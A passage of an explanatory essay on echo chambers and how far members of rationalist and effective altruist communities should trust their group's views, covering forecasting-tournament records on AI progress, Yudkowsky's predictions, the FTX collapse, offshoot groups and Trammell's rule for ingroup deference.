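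Reviews of the field have found that whether a study finds echo chambers depends heavily on its method. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* examined 55 studies. All those that found clear evidence of echo chambers used records of what people did online, while those that found none relied on what people said about themselves. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 129 studies. Studies of whether people mostly interact with others like themselves tend to find echo chambers, while studies of what people see across all their media tend not to. In *Echo chamber dynamics on social media*, Diaz Ruiz (2026) thinks the evidence is mixed partly because the "echo chamber hypothesis" is not a single testable claim.

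An invented comparison of two diet forums shows how studies could disagree without any of them being wrong.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who read outside criticism last month | 90% | 10% |
| Replies that go to people with the same view | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a member believes a regular's report of a trial | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that a member believes an equally good report from an outsider | 15% | 70% |

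A study of exposure would find an echo chamber only on Forum B, a study of trust only on Forum A, and a study of interaction on both. By Nguyen's definitions, Forum A is an echo chamber and Forum B is an epistemic bubble. Outside articles might change many minds on Forum B, but members of Forum A have already read them.

Nguyen objects that researchers have used data on exposure to argue that echo chambers hardly exist, when such data can only be evidence against bubbles. The objection is right, but it also means that we can't tell from the low percentages in the Reuters Institute's review how common echo chambers in Nguyen's sense are. Few studies measure trust within a real community. The experiments in which people preferred like-minded advisers did measure trust, but the participants weren't members of a group that had taught them whom to believe.

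### Who speaks and who stays silent

Another limitation of studies of online interaction is that they can only record people who say something. To study those who don't, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen recruited 520 Americans, randomly assigned them to six private Reddit communities, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks (*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, 2025).

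People who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing. But among people who did post, those with the same complaints posted more. An unpleasant discussion may therefore silence some of the people who dislike it while others join in. The researchers didn't randomly assign these perceptions, so people who post a lot may also just have more unpleasant exchanges.

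A randomized experiment tested two ways to even out participation. Paying people to comment narrowed the gap between active and silent members, while encouraging civility had no detectable effect. Payment probably worked because it gave quiet people a reason to comment, but few communities could afford it.

Uneven participation distorts visible opinion only if active and silent members hold different views. Suppose 60 of the diet forum's 100 members believe that fasting slows ageing and 40 doubt it. If each believer writes five comments a month and each doubter writes one, 88% of the comments will come from believers. If each doubter wrote three, their opponents' share would fall to 71%, and the forum would look less united even though nobody had changed their mind.

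The Reddit participants discussed politics with strangers in groups the researchers had created. Members of a voluntary community have more to lose from an argument, such as friends or a reputation, and those who dislike the discussion can leave. A forum's comments could therefore be even less representative of everyone who has taken an interest in it.

### What carries over to intellectual communities

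Research on party politics says little about how common echo chambers are among intellectual communities. A community of 20,000 people in a country of 300 million includes one person in 15,000, so a national survey of 2,000 people would have only about a one in eight chance of including even one member. Someone can read a wide range of political news and still hear only one side about fasting. The Reuters Institute's review found little research even on echo chambers in public discussions of science. Nguyen suspects that echo chambers have formed around particular diets, exercise programmes, styles of therapy and academic subdisciplines, but offers only personal observation as evidence.

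The findings about perception are more likely to apply outside politics. People overlooked disagreement with their friends even on silly questions, so party politics doesn't explain why they do it. The difference between voices that are missing and voices that are distrusted applies to any subject on which people rely on others.

Nguyen's definitions suggest some signs that a newcomer could look for.

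| | Neither problem | Epistemic bubble | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members describe outside critics | They discuss the arguments and recommend some critics | They seldom mention any | They call them corrupt, foolish or hostile, whatever they argue |
| Whether members read criticism | They read it in full | They rarely come across it | They read mostly excerpts that regulars post to mock |
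| What happens to a member who takes up a criticism | Others answer it, and some change their minds | Others are interested because it is new to them | Others question the member's motives or loyalty |

A community that describes its critics harshly isn't necessarily an echo chamber, because some critics deserve it. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. The test is whether members have a reason to distrust the particular critic. The regulars might say they dismiss a trial because its sponsor sells a competing diet. But if they accept trials by companies that sell fasting kits, the sponsor is probably not their real reason.

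It is easier to check whether members read criticism, but this mainly helps to rule out a bubble. Members of an echo chamber may read a lot of criticism and be able to recite every objection, along with a reason not to trust the person who made it. A forum could test for this distrust by showing 50 members a critique of the case for fasting under a regular's name and another 50 the same critique under an outside doctor's name, then telling them afterwards what it had done. If 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second found it convincing, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A small gap might be reasonable if the regulars had a better record than doctors on such questions, but they would need a very good record to justify a gap that large.

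The most informative sign is probably how the regulars treat a member who takes up a criticism. If they reject outside doctors for bad arguments or bad motives, they should still listen when a member they have trusted for years makes a better version of the argument. If they then stop trusting that member, their trust depended on agreement. The nurse may be able to find such a case in the forum's archives without having to raise a criticism herself, although the regulars may have deleted the discussion.

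## The record of the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Rationalists and effective altruists have argued in public for many years, and their forum archives show what many members predicted and, in some cases, how the predictions turned out.

That archive is difficult to score fairly, partly because people remember successes better than failures. Suppose members make 200 bold predictions and 40 come true. If people remember half the successes and a tenth of the failures, they will recall 20 successes and 16 failures, and think the community was right 56% of the time when the true figure is 20%.

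Members also disagree with one another. A mostly rationalist team wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI soon overtakes human ability. The 2026 essay *effective altruism has very good epistemics*, which defends how the movement forms its beliefs, credits Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known philosophers, with all the best arguments against an imminent "intelligence explosion". Whichever way AI develops, somebody in these communities will have predicted it. Scoring the community as a whole would require deciding beforehand whose forecast counts, for example the median member's.

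It isn't always clear what counts as a success, either. The essay credits effective altruists with recognising that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top global priority, is correct. A commenter objected that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, so it can't show that anyone's way of finding the truth works. The essay also counts the Trump administration's cuts to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, as a vindication, because effective altruists had long stressed the importance of health aid. Another commenter replied that politics had destroyed the aid, and critics had accused the movement of neglecting politics.

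### Pandemics and Covid-19

The communities' assessment of Covid-19 is one of their two most cited successes. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the writer Ozy Brennan credits rationalists with being right about the pandemic while many others said that masks didn't work and that only hypochondriacs were worried.

The claim about masks is fairly easy to check because official advice changed on known dates. The US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks on 29 February 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April. Any American who recommended masks between those dates was up to five weeks ahead of the government. Those early recommendations were a success, but people in several Asian countries were already wearing masks, and a full assessment would include everything else rationalists predicted about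 the virus in those weeks.

Effective altruists had also warned for years that a large pandemic was possible. According to the 2026 essay, they were among the only people thinking seriously about preparing for one. That seems exaggerated, since the US government published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005.

A warning without a date is also weak evidence of good judgment. In the century before Covid-19, three influenza pandemics each killed roughly a million people or more, which suggests a chance of about 3% a year, or 26% in a decade. Suppose effective altruists had put the chance for the coming decade at 50% and everyone else had relied on the historical rate. The arrival of Covid-19 would then roughly double the odds that effective altruists were the better judges (0.50 ÷ 0.26 = 1.9). Effective altruists have a stronger claim to having treated pandemics as a priority when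 most people didn't, but that shows good priorities more than accurate forecasting.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The other success is AI, where researchers have scored some of the forecasts. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters greatly underestimated progress, then underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and experts did even worse.

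The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier, allows a closer comparison. It ran from June to October 2022, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. So the experts are a rough stand-in for the community, though most had never been to a meetup.

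By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
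| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts' forecasts were more accurate on every question. AI systems have since proved famous open problems in mathematics, so the olympiad result was not a fluke.

How much credit the experts deserve depends on whether the four questions count as separate tests. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on all four. If the questions count as one, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

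It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage came from effective altruism. If all of it did, people's answers would depend only on whether they had attended a meetup, whichever group they were in. Attendees would then have needed to assign about 51% to these outcomes, and everyone else about 6%, to produce averages of 24.6% and 9.7%. That gap seems too large, so knowledge of AI probably explains part of the advantage. The calculation is rough because the 42% attendance figure covers experts on every subject, and the share may have been higher among those who studied AI.

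Still, knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough to predict its progress well. The experts in Steinhardt's comparison underestimated progress more than the forecasters did, while the experts in the tournament underestimated it less than the forecasters. The tournament may have attracted experts who already took fast progress seriously, many of them through effective altruism. If so, the community's influence was useful in this case.

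Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears, and those answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in whatever technology they study, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt those on hydrogen.

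Both groups have another reason to be modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

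One informal comparison favours the communities. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had both done very well in contests run by Scott Alexander, and that both put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter also warned that the sample was tiny and included only those Alexander had happened to notice.

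*AI 2027* can't yet be scored. Its authors pushed their forecast back to 2029 within months of publication, according to a commenter on the 2026 essay. The commenter gave them credit for the revision but criticised 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organisation, for promoting the original as "research-based". The single year in the title also hides most of the forecasters' uncertainty. Another commenter said that the dates each of the two main forecasters considered plausible for superintelligence spanned more than a century.

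### Why short-run scores don't settle long-run risks

The communities care most about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but the tournament's scores are little help in answering that. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe of any kind by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought these disasters were.

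This is partly because the two sides' short-run forecasts were fairly similar. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about AI in the near future than about the risks from AI. If two people both give an event in 2025 a 30% chance, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Both findings would be expected if, as the paper suggests, people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

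But the worried participants could have a better reason for their forecasts. Many arguments about AI risk concern what happens after AI becomes more capable than people, so those who accept them needn't expect anything unusual before then. The forecasts are consistent with both explanations.

The forecasts may also be unstable. The tournament's report includes a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that people who agree to spend months debating extinction risk are unusually open to strange ideas, which could raise the experts' estimates.

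More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Both figures look low after the progress of the past four years, but the answer will depend on the judgment of Bostrom alone, and he helped start the debate about AI risk.

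### Yudkowsky's forecasts

The communities have also long argued about the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to persuade them that AI is dangerous. In 2022, he began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded by collecting those of his earlier predictions that its author considered dramatic and overconfident.

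Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions about technology failed. In 1999, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his institute's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The third main example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could rewrite its own code. He suggested that world economic output might then grow by 20 orders of magnitude, or a hundred billion billion times, in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and data.

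By late 2026, Hanson's side of that argument looks stronger, because the leading AI systems depend on enormous data centres. Yudkowsky was partly right, since AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI. But it does this work inside some of the world's richest companies, and the growth he described hasn't happened.

The post acknowledges that it deliberately chose bad predictions and that a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first prediction and has disowned what he wrote in 2001 or earlier. His defenders also point out that he called the 2001 date "only a guess". The post responds that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles his present one, since in both he expresses great confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

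A better defence is that original thinkers should expect a mixed record, because only people who make bold claims can be badly wrong. Defenders also point out that the effective altruism movement has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views on AI, which they consider stronger evidence than any list of mistakes. But this shift is weak evidence that he was right, because he helped to shape the community.

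The two sides may be judging different things, since Yudkowsky could be an excellent source of ideas even if people shouldn't adopt his probabilities. Suppose a pioneer gives each of ten strange ideas a 90% chance of being true, everyone else gives each a 5% chance, and three turn out to be true. On the Brier scale, where lower scores are better, the pioneer scores 1.14 and everyone else 0.55. Yet the pioneer found three important truths that the others dismissed. A reader who took all ten ideas seriously but gave each a 30% chance would have scored 0.42, better than either.

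### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and most famous supporters until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

Sam Bankman-Fried's fall damaged the effective altruism movement's finances and its reputation for good judgment. The people who ran the FTX Future Fund, the charity that distributed much of his money, had prioritized foreseeing threats to humanity's survival, but they failed to foresee that FTX would collapse and end the fund. Critics concluded that they were unlikely to be better at foreseeing threats to larger and more distant systems.

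The 2026 essay replies that most people thought Bankman-Fried was a nice philanthropist, that financial markets didn't see the fraud coming either, and that effective altruists condemned him quickly and strongly once it came out. Even if true, this shows only that effective altruists were no worse than the public at judging him. Defenders of the movement usually claim that its members form beliefs better than the public does, and many members had known Bankman-Fried for years. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of the movement's leaders had been warned about him long before FTX collapsed.

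One case can't show that effective altruists are poor judges in general, and someone who is bad at spotting fraud could still be good at predicting technology. But members had strong reasons to think well of Bankman-Fried, because he was one of them, he shared their aims, and many of their projects depended on his money. Members of the nurse's forum would have a similar reason to think well of a company that sells fasting kits if it offered to pay for the forum's servers.

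### The offshoot groups

The most disturbing failures are the small groups that have formed around the rationalist community. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with them, counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The best known is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Leverage Research set out to develop a complete theory of psychology but became absorbed in the occult. Eventually some of its researchers had to work around one another's beliefs about demons to decide who would buy the groceries. Black Lotus was a Burning Man festival camp whose leader taught members that people act from hidden, selfish motives.

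Brennan blames the ideas more than academics who study such groups usually do. Most of Brennan's interviewees said the beliefs were the main cause, though isolation and pressure had made things worse. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) in which one should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murdering a witness against members of the group seems to have had little contact with its leader beyond reading her blog.

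Two rationalist virtues may have contributed. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", the willingness to do unusual things or break rules to reach one's goals. Together they make a person's mistakes much more harmful, because a long chain of plausible steps that is good enough for an interesting blog post may not justify an irreversible act.

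Distrust of ordinary experts can also make people easier to lead. Some rationalists learn that society is wrong about important things, realise they can't do better alone, and look for someone who can. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". This resembles the echo chambers Nguyen describes.

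Brennan also compares groups that went wrong with groups that didn't. Members of Benton House, an early shared house for rationalists, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and cooking thirty eggs in a wok. Members of the harmful groups remembered ten-hour conversations about one another's motives. Even within Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to be healthier. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches courses on thinking, mostly tested its new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. The healthier groups worked on tasks where failure was easy to see, while the others had little besides their own members' opinions to correct them.

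Nobody has made the comparison needed to judge the whole community by these cases. If six groups had 20 members each, their 120 members would be 0.6% of a community of 20,000. Whether that is unusual depends on the figure for other communities that attract young people with serious problems and grand ambitions, such as new religious movements or the therapy groups that have long flourished in California. Brennan describes the rationalist community as a whole as remarkably functional, but six violent deaths are a lot for a community of that size.

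### Criticism of how the movement works

Effective altruists also defer to experienced members, though Brennan thinks this mostly leads to poorly thought-out views about charities. Critics inside the movement see a more serious problem in its preference for "value-aligned" colleagues, who share its aims and much of its outlook.

Preferring people who agree on the basics makes sense in the short run, because they can get on with their work. But funders tend to support people who think as they do. Those people move between the movement's organisations and sometimes become funders themselves, and newcomers learn which views will help them get a job. Members who prize intelligence may also hesitate to question a respected leader, in case they seem not to have understood. Critics think that effective altruists welcome small disagreements but discourage fundamental ones, and say that some members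 keep quiet about their doubts for fear of losing respect or funding.

In surveys between 2014 and 2019, 64% to 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with about 23% of philosophers. This difference could reflect pressure to conform within the movement, but selection could explain all of it, because a movement devoted to doing the most good would attract consequentialists anyway.

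Other critics use research on collective intelligence to argue that a community needs diversity, equality and openness to outside sources to reach the truth. They consider effective altruism homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and therefore at risk of groupthink. Their proposals include hiring people with no previous involvement in the movement, and having organisations state, before they commission research, how they would respond to each possible finding, which would help to stop them explaining away results they didn't like.

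The research supports these critics less than they suggest. Groupthink theory has done poorly in experiments, and the best-known theorem in favour of diversity is weak evidence about real groups. Shared error is a stronger basis for the criticism, because a crowd gains little from its size if its members make the same errors. This weakens the 2026 essay's argument that groups of careful, brilliant people reach the movement's conclusions together and that crowds tend to be wiser than individuals.

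Research on AI safety has drawn a similar complaint. Much of it has appeared on the communities' own forums, without review by outside experts. According to one critic who works in the field, a blog post can make a claim seem worth looking into, and many people then repeat that it is. Readers take this interest as a sign that the claim is plausible, and researchers soon build on it, although nobody has shown that it is true. A false claim could gain acceptance just as easily this way. Defenders reply that journals are slow and that it is hard to find one willing to publish strange new ideas. The critic's own work partly answers them, since his argument that advanced AI could kill everyone passed peer review.

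Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *disciplined iconoclasm*, argues that when effective altruists go wrong, they tend to depart from expert consensus too readily. It quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

### How defenders reply

Effective altruist organisations pay for criticism of their own work, and few political or charitable movements do anything similar. They have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best critiques, and the movement's main forum has several separate categories for criticism. Open Philanthropy also paid for the long debate about AI risk between sceptics and concerned participants.

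The movement also tolerates rival causes. It includes both people who buy mosquito nets to prevent malaria and people who worry about the suffering of shrimp, even though the second group may put off donors to malaria prevention. Members with unpopular views on AI have said that they kept their friends and still reached the final rounds of job applications. This is some evidence that the movement doesn't punish dissent, although people who felt unwelcome are more likely to have left and less likely to be asked.

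Defenders admit that critics are received more warmly if they are already well known in the movement or use its vocabulary. A prize also shows only that judges liked a critique. Counting the winning critiques that changed what an organisation funded or believed would be more informative.

According to the 2026 essay, effective altruists reject some falsehoods that would suit them. For example, many of them worry about AI, but hardly any embrace claims that it uses alarming amounts of water. Checking whether people follow the evidence against their own interests is a good kind of test. But this is a single example, and water use has little to do with why effective altruists worry about AI, so they lose almost nothing by rejecting the claim.

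The essay's author used to wonder whether the movement's main ideas had been properly vetted, but became much more confident after getting to know its leaders and finding them brilliant and meticulous. That is evidence of how hard the leaders work, but the nurse also came to trust the regulars by getting to know them. The author still thinks that many effective altruists have taken some implausible beliefs from the rationalists and hold them with extreme confidence.

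### What a proper test would need

Brennan observes that the clearest cases of rationalists being right concern events in the outside world rather than human nature. The wider record mostly fits this pattern. Members did well on masks and the direction of AI progress, but badly when they had to judge a donor or a charismatic leader. No event could confirm the communities' most distinctive views, which concern wild animal suffering and the far future.

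The pattern is only suggestive, because people picked these cases after they knew how they had turned out. A proper test would fix the predictions and a rule for combining members' answers in advance, and would publish every result. It would also need many more questions than the tournament has resolved. Suppose the majority of a panel of members is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the majority of a comparison panel is right on 60%. The test would need about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 38 questions, the gap would have to be about 30 percentage points for the same chance. Asking for probabilities would extract more information from each question, but including many questions about the same technology would reduce the information each one adds.

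The comparison group matters just as much. Members could outperform the general public simply because they are better educated, so the fairest comparison would be with people of similar education and subject knowledge who had never joined. Researchers could also test newcomers when they arrive and again two years later, including those who leave. Any advantage newcomers had on arrival would be due to selection. If those who stayed improved more than similar people who never joined, the community had probably helped them.

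The choice of questions also matters, because a list made up mostly of AI benchmarks would favour the communities, while one about climate technology probably wouldn't. Critics should write some of the questions, since a community's worst surprises may involve things its members would never think to ask about. In early 2022, for example, a critic could have asked effective altruists how likely their most famous donor was to face criminal charges within two years.

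## How much weight a member should give the group's view

Nobody has run such a test, so members have to decide how far to trust their community without one. Suppose that, from her own reading alone, the nurse would put the probability that fasting slows ageing at 30%. The forum's regulars put it at 80%, and most doctors at 10%. The regulars say the gap exists because doctors haven't read the studies. That may be true, but a theorem about disagreement implies that it can't be the whole explanation.

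### Why information alone can't explain a standing disagreement

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of a claim if they have the same prior and know each other to be rational. A prior here is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing any evidence, and being rational means updating by Bayes' rule. Each person must also know that the other knows all this, and so on.

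As Trammell explains in *Ingroup Deference*, the theorem allows people to have different credences if they don't know whose is higher. If Jack checks the weather forecast and Jill doesn't, she can't tell which way his credence in rain has moved. Once she sees him reach for an umbrella, she should expect rain too.

Suppose two forum members both start at 50% on a claim, and each reads a different study. One ends up at 80% and the other at 33%. If they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. One study favoured the claim by 4 to 1 and the other counted against it by 2 to 1, so both members should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the second member had ended up at 67% instead, both should have moved to 89%, higher than either had reached alone.

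Doctors could learn from the regulars in the same way. If they thought the regulars had started with the same prior and reasoned well, they would have moved towards the regulars' view without reading any studies. Since they haven't, they must suspect that the regulars either started out inclined to believe in fasting or reasoned badly. The regulars must suspect something similar about the doctors.

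People sometimes say they can trust Eliezer Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg about the risk of an AI catastrophe because Zuckerberg hasn't engaged with the arguments. Trammell replies that Yudkowsky's long study of the subject is evidence for the risk, but Zuckerberg's continued disbelief despite that study is evidence against it. That seems right if Zuckerberg has given Yudkowsky's opinion some thought, but his disbelief is much weaker evidence if he has ignored it.

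Trammell thinks that members don't avoid the problem by giving everyone's opinion equal weight, because someone still has to decide whose opinions count and how to combine them. He used to take roughly this approach in his own research, assuming that effective altruists knew no more than other people and differed only in their goals.

### Using what members know about a belief's history

Long-standing members often know better than outsiders how the group came to its beliefs. Trammell's rule is to move towards a group's unusual belief if the group's members started with typical views and changed them because of research, and to move away from it, towards everyone else's view, if their views were unusual from the start.

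In his example, half the population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in a claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. A researcher investigates the claim. Everyone agrees beforehand that there is a 10% chance that her findings will justify raising a person's credence by 1/6, a 10% chance that they will justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that she will find nothing useful. Everyone then learns that her credence is now 1/2.

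She could be an enthusiast who found nothing, or a sceptic who found support for the claim. Sceptics and enthusiasts are equally common, but finding nothing was eight times as likely as finding support. Someone who knows only her current credence should therefore think there is a 1/9 chance that she found support, and should raise their own credence by

1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54.

| What the onlooker knows about the researcher | Onlooker who started at 1/3 | Onlooker who started at 1/2 |
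|---|---|---|
| Only that she is now at 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| She was a sceptic and found support | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| She was an enthusiast and found nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An onlooker who knows that she was a sceptic can justify an unusual belief without claiming to be wiser than anyone else. Half the population is still at 35%, but he can be confident that 1/2 isn't too high, because a sceptic with his information would end up there. This holds even if he can't decide which starting point is more reasonable.

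Real members are seldom sure how a belief arose. In this example, a member who thinks there is a probability r that the researcher found support should raise her credence by r ÷ 6. Outsiders put r at 11%, which takes them from 33% to 35%. A sceptical member who puts it at 50% should go to 42%, but one who puts it at 5% should go only to 34%. So members should give the group's view more weight than outsiders do only if research did more to shape it than outsiders would guess.

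Trammell applies the rule to effective altruists' views on three subjects:

- **Extinction from AI:** Members should give the movement's view slightly more weight than other people's. Many effective altruists were worried before there was much research, and newcomers who found the worry crazy tended to leave, but Trammell thinks research played a somewhat larger part than outside sceptics would expect.
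- **Explosive economic growth from AI:** Members should give the movement's view much more weight, because many effective altruists, including Trammell, started with ordinary expectations and changed their minds after a lot of research.
- **Polyamory:** Members should give the movement's view less weight. Outsiders might assume that such careful people had thought it through, but Trammell suspects that they have thought about it no more than anyone else, and that the movement simply attracts people who are open to unusual ways of living.

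Trammell acknowledges that it is puzzling that investors haven't looked into why some people expect explosive economic growth, since they could make a lot of money by knowing it was coming. Perhaps they thought it too unlikely to be worth their time, or decided that it wouldn't change how they should invest. Members who think they know better than outsiders need a similar explanation for why outsiders haven't looked into the question. The nurse has a possible one, since drug companies would gain little from proving that skipping meals works. She would have more trouble finding one if the forum's favourite treatment were a patented drug.

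One reader objected that a good record can also justify trust in views a group held from the start. If effective altruists are open to science-fiction scenarios by temperament, and such scenarios keep coming true, then their temperament looks like a good guide. Trammell replied that outsiders can see this record too, so a member who is more impressed by it than outsiders are needs a reason to think they are underrating it, such as inside knowledge of it.

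Such inside knowledge may be fairly common, because few people score a group's predictions. Most outsiders have probably never read the results of the forecasting tournament in which experts, many with some link to effective altruism, did better than superforecasters on AI. A member who has read them can reasonably give the movement's forecasts of AI progress more weight than outsiders do, but the results are no reason to trust its views on unrelated subjects such as polyamory.

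Another reader pointed out that the rule is hard to apply. Toby Ord, for example, was worried about threats to humanity's survival by 2009, but it isn't obvious whether he had new arguments or an unusual prior. The reader had also noticed that people who spend a lot of time with a community usually come to think it better informed than they expected. Since most people know only one community that well, the rule could lead them to defer to it and not to others that deserve the same respect. Trammell accepted both points as problems with applying the rule. The nurse could partly correct for her familiarity with the forum by spending a month on a rival one.

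### Sharing the group's views on everything

Trammell argues that a member who ends up with the group's unusual view on most disputed questions should be more suspicious, because a group is likely to hold some of its unusual views for arbitrary reasons. But some views imply others. For example, someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone must also think it may soon kill at least a quarter of humanity. Some groups may also be better informed than others on many subjects.

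Joshi thinks such clusters should make people less confident, and Hedden thinks the opposite. To show how strongly views cluster in US politics, Joshi cites a survey of 406 people. Support for a carbon tax correlated with support for same-sex marriage at 0.38, nearly as strongly as height correlates with weight among male students.

Joshi's argument doesn't apply to people whose views all follow from one principle, as a libertarian's might. Effective altruists could say this about some of their views, since concern for shrimp and for people in the far future can both follow from the principle that suffering matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs. But if the principle is wrong, all the views that follow from it may be wrong too. The exception also doesn't cover effective altruists' views about when AI will overtake human ability, since those can't follow from a moral principle.

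Hedden and Joshi disagree less about single questions than they seem to. Hedden thinks that if two clusters disagree and a member has no other evidence about which is right, her confidence in each disputed answer should fall to about 50%.

Suppose there are seven such questions, and she would normally have a 60% chance of being right about each. In Hedden's model, one of the two clusters consists of independent thinkers who are right about everything, and the other consists of a leader's followers. If she is equally likely to be in either cluster, her chance of being right about all seven rises from about 3% to about 50%, while her chance of being right about any one falls from 60% to about 50%. But if far more people copy a leader than think for themselves, a typical member is more likely to be in the leader's cluster.

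Members can look for evidence of which kind of cluster they are in. The most important evidence is on the disputed questions themselves. Members can also try to remember whether they worked out their views themselves or took them from someone else. Hedden's most unusual suggestion is to look at how many people almost agree with the group. Independent thinkers make scattered mistakes, so many of them will get just one question wrong, whereas people who copy a leader will match the leader exactly.

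Suppose 5,000 independent thinkers each answer seven questions with 60% accuracy, and another 1,000 people copy a leader who got four right.

| | Give exactly these answers | Differ on one question |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 140 | 653 |
| The leader's answers | 1,041 | 297 |

If most of the forum's members share the founder's exact views on sugar, fasting, vaccines and sunscreen, they probably didn't arrive at them separately. It would be more reassuring if most members agreed with the founder on three of the four topics but differed on which three. This test fails if members copy the founder on most questions but not all, because their disagreements with the founder will then be scattered too.

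Sartwell (2015) goes further than Joshi, arguing in *Anti-Social Epistemology* that people who dissent from their own group's consensus on a factual question are more likely to be right than those who share it. The argument is about groups whose members have no special access to the evidence. If the evidence on some question is evenly balanced but nearly all left-wingers give one answer and nearly all right-wingers give the other, most of them can't be going by the evidence.

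Dissenters can be right more often than members who agree with the group, but only if the consensus is right little more than half the time. Suppose 80% of members always repeat the consensus, and the other 20% judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. If the consensus is right half the time, dissenters are right 60% of the time and those who agree with the group are right 51% of the time. If the consensus is right 70% of the time, those figures become 39% and 71%. Sartwell also makes an exception for groups whose members have relevant knowledge, such as mathematicians judging a proof. The argument therefore seems to count more against the forum's shared views on politics than against its views on diet.

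### Deferring to people who share one's values

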